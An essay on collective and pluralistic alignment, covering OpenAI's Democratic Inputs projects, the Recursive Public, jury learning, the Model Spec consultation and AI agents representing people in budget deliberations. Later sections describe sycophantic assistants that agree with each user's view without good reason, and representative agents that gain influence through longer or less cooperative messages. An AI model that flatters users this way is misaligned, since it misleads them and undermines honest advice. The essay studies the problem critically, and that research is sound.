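Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed the ten projects and interviewed members of several teams. They suspect that more universal values are less useful for deciding what to do. For example, Republicans and Democrats might both accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but a developer couldn't work out from that how an assistant should handle everyday requests.

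Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar criticism of the public constitution and argue that their cards avoid the problem. The cards are more specific. "Help her find people with more life experience" gives a model more guidance than "respect tradition". General principles have some use too. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make models relatively harmless, while specific ones helped steer finer details of behaviour.

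General principles are least useful when they conflict. The public constitution includes one principle favoring the most law-abiding response and another favoring the response that best respects human rights. If a gay user lives in a country where homosexuality is a crime, these principles may require different answers. Huang and colleagues concede that they left such trade-offs to the model.

A team at the University of Washington, also funded by OpenAI, asked participants about specific cases instead of principles, and saw the results as a supplement to a constitution. In one case, a guest refuses to leave someone's apartment. The researchers varied details such as the state and the length of the stay, and participants chose among possible replies. These choices can guide a model where a principle is too vague. But participants may want different replies, and then someone still has to decide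 between them.

A later experiment shows how much the task can affect agreement. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated people and write a policy for governing groups of AI agents. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the first opportunity. When they then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the results varied more. AI agents may be more agreeable than people, but an organiser can use the same check with people. If everyone endorses privacy, safety and free expression, the organiser can ask them to divide 100 points among the three.

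### The Recursive Public

Another of the ten teams had members from the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. According to Moats and Ganguly, its project started from the idea that overemphasising consensus can be dangerous because it conceals the variety of people's opinions.

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the results of one discussion set the agenda for the next. Participants first said what they thought AI governance should prioritise. The organisers then took a contested subject and asked more narrowly whether an AI's answers on topics such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with the local culture.

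| Participants | Question | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International group | What should the priorities be? | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Taiwanese group | Should answers vary with local culture? | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| International youth group | Should answers vary with local culture? | 51 | 2 | 0 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people may agree on broad questions about AI but divide over specific decisions. The table supports this only partly, because different people answered the two questions and the Taiwanese group agreed on more than half of its statements. About half of the international participants worked in or around AI, so their priorities may not be typical.

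The youth group was also less divided than it appears in the table. Its members voted 207 to 55 against the idea that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries. Counting only the statements that members supported would miss this broad agreement. But they also agreed, by 144 votes to 106, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' traditions. Someone who saw only one of these votes could badly misjudge what the group wanted.

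The organisers reported the opposing positions instead of looking for one principle that covered both. In Taiwan, about 40 people also met in person to continue the discussion. However, nobody had promised to act on the results. Moats and Ganguly found that many of the teams they interviewed thought OpenAI was not very interested in them, although the company invited some teams to collaborate further.

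### Keeping several views inside the system

A developer can also keep the disagreement in the model. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which the person using a system chooses the mix of people on a "jury." The system predicts how each juror would judge an item, such as an online comment, and bases its decision on those predictions.

Suppose a comment mocks a group that makes up 10 percent of a website's users. If 80 percent of that group and 30 percent of everyone else find it harmful, then on average 35 percent of a jury that mirrors the users would favour removing it. If half the jurors came from the group, the average would be 55 percent. The method makes the choice of jury explicit, so others can challenge it. But the person who picks the jury has a lot of power, and the jury's decision still overrules some of its members.

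Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three broader ways for a model to reflect different values in 2024. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, summarise these forms of "pluralistic alignment". Each would lead to a different answer if someone asked whether to close the Bloomfield Track:

| Form | What the model does | Answer about the track |
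|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the range of reasonable views | Gives the main arguments for closing it, limiting traffic and improving it |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen set of values | Argues for closure if the user asks for a conservationist's view |
| Distributional | Matches how common each view is in a population | Favours closure in 58 percent of its answers if 58 percent of residents do |

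The first form suits a resident who is still undecided, and the second suits a campaigner preparing a speech. The third can help a researcher simulate a survey, but it would be odd in an adviser because two residents with the same question could get opposite recommendations by chance.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's largest published consultation on the document, which involved about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Before the consultation, OpenAI ran pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people.

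Participants, who did not have to read the Model Spec, each saw 5 to 20 requests chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

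When participants as a group disagreed with the Model Spec, researchers and AI models proposed changes, and OpenAI staff reviewed them. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It left disagreements among participants for future research. Because it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd", it avoided the cases in which a developer most needs a way to decide.

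OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. It notes that participants judged each reply without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might accept erotic content in a single conversation without considering children's safety. The company suggests that it could eventually have several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting different values. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

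Fazelpour and Fleisher, who criticised developers for discarding minority judgments about toxic comments, offer a way to assess projects like this one. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified removal or weakening of relevant disagreement during AI development. They don't think developers should keep every disagreement. They say developers should first ask whether a disagreement could teach them something and whose perspectives would help, then organise the work so people can share their reasons as well as their verdicts, and finally record what remains in dispute.

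By that standard, OpenAI did well to collect people's reasons and publish its data, because other researchers can look for the disagreements it set aside. Huang and colleagues published their data too. But a user who reads only the final rules cannot tell which were disputed or what the losing side wanted. A developer could add a short note to each disputed rule, giving the main objection and the share of participants who raised it.

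Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that disagreement matters beyond political and moral questions. If most participants see no problem with an answer about a medicine, but two nurses say it could lead to an overdose, the developer should investigate before counting votes.

### Agents that speak for people

Few people have time to take part in every consultation. Anthis and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could stand in for them. Each of 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, let an agent speak for them after interviewing them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

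Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled". In nearly 6,000 earlier discussions among agents representing simulated people, the researchers found that an agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude rather than any of the four other models tested. If some people learn which instructions work, they could gain influence without having better arguments.

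Agents make it easier to include more people, but the process still ended in one budget. To show what remained in dispute, an organiser would also have to publish the budgets people wanted at the start and ask them whether they could accept the result.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

Even if a developer's rules reflect many values, each user may encounter only their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how this can happen when developers train assistants on people's ratings, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them to accurate or balanced ones. A conservationist who asks about the Bloomfield Track may hear that closing it is sensible, while a tour operator may hear that keeping it open is sensible. The assistant has expressed both views, but neither user has had to consider the other's.

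They call this "sycophantic consensus" and propose three remedies. The assistant should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only when it has a reason to. For example, it shouldn't give way if the tour operator simply repeats that the track must stay open, but it should reconsider if the operator shows that an alternative route floods every year.

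In a small test on disputed moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view without good reason. Newer models have since replaced both, so the result may not apply to current assistants. The researchers also recognise that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that people with different values may disagree about it.

This problem affects the steerable form of pluralism in particular. A user who asks for a conservationist's view knows what they are getting, but one whose assistant has guessed their politics without telling them may take its agreement as independent support. Assistants that adapt to a user's values should therefore say so and make it easy to see another view.

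### Does one model need one rule?

Moats and Ganguly point out that OpenAI's programme seemed to assume a single general model for everyone. But one team in the programme worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace its pictures to the artists whose work it drew on, so that those artists could be credited or paid. A community with its own model can choose rules that suit its members, but they may still disagree, and their rules may affect people outside the community.

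A general assistant doesn't need the same rule for every question either. If a Catholic and an atheist each want help thinking through a decision about their own life, the assistant can work from each person's values. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to this kind of customisation within limits meant to prevent serious harm.

The case for a common rule is stronger when an answer affects other people. A user's values can't settle whether an assistant should help with a scam, because the victim has a stake in the answer. Helping one person write a persuasive political message may seem harmless, but OpenAI's reviewers also had to consider what would happen if someone used the same permission to manipulate people on a large scale.

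Varying the rules by country is harder to defend than varying them by user. A woman who asks about her rights may disagree with her country's dominant tradition, and an assistant that follows the tradition would then be siding against her. The youth group's vote against different answers on women's rights suggests many people would object.

Presenting several views also requires a shared rule about which views to include. Under the public constitution, responses should give information that reflects "all sides of a situation" but should not expand on conspiracy theories. Someone has to decide which requirement applies to a question about vaccines. Participants in OpenAI's consultation disagreed with the Model Spec on this kind of subject.

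After asking participants what the assistant should do, developers could ask whether it may do something different for people who disagree. If most people on both sides say yes, developers can let users choose. If not, they need a common rule and a method for choosing it, which they must announce before the votes come in.
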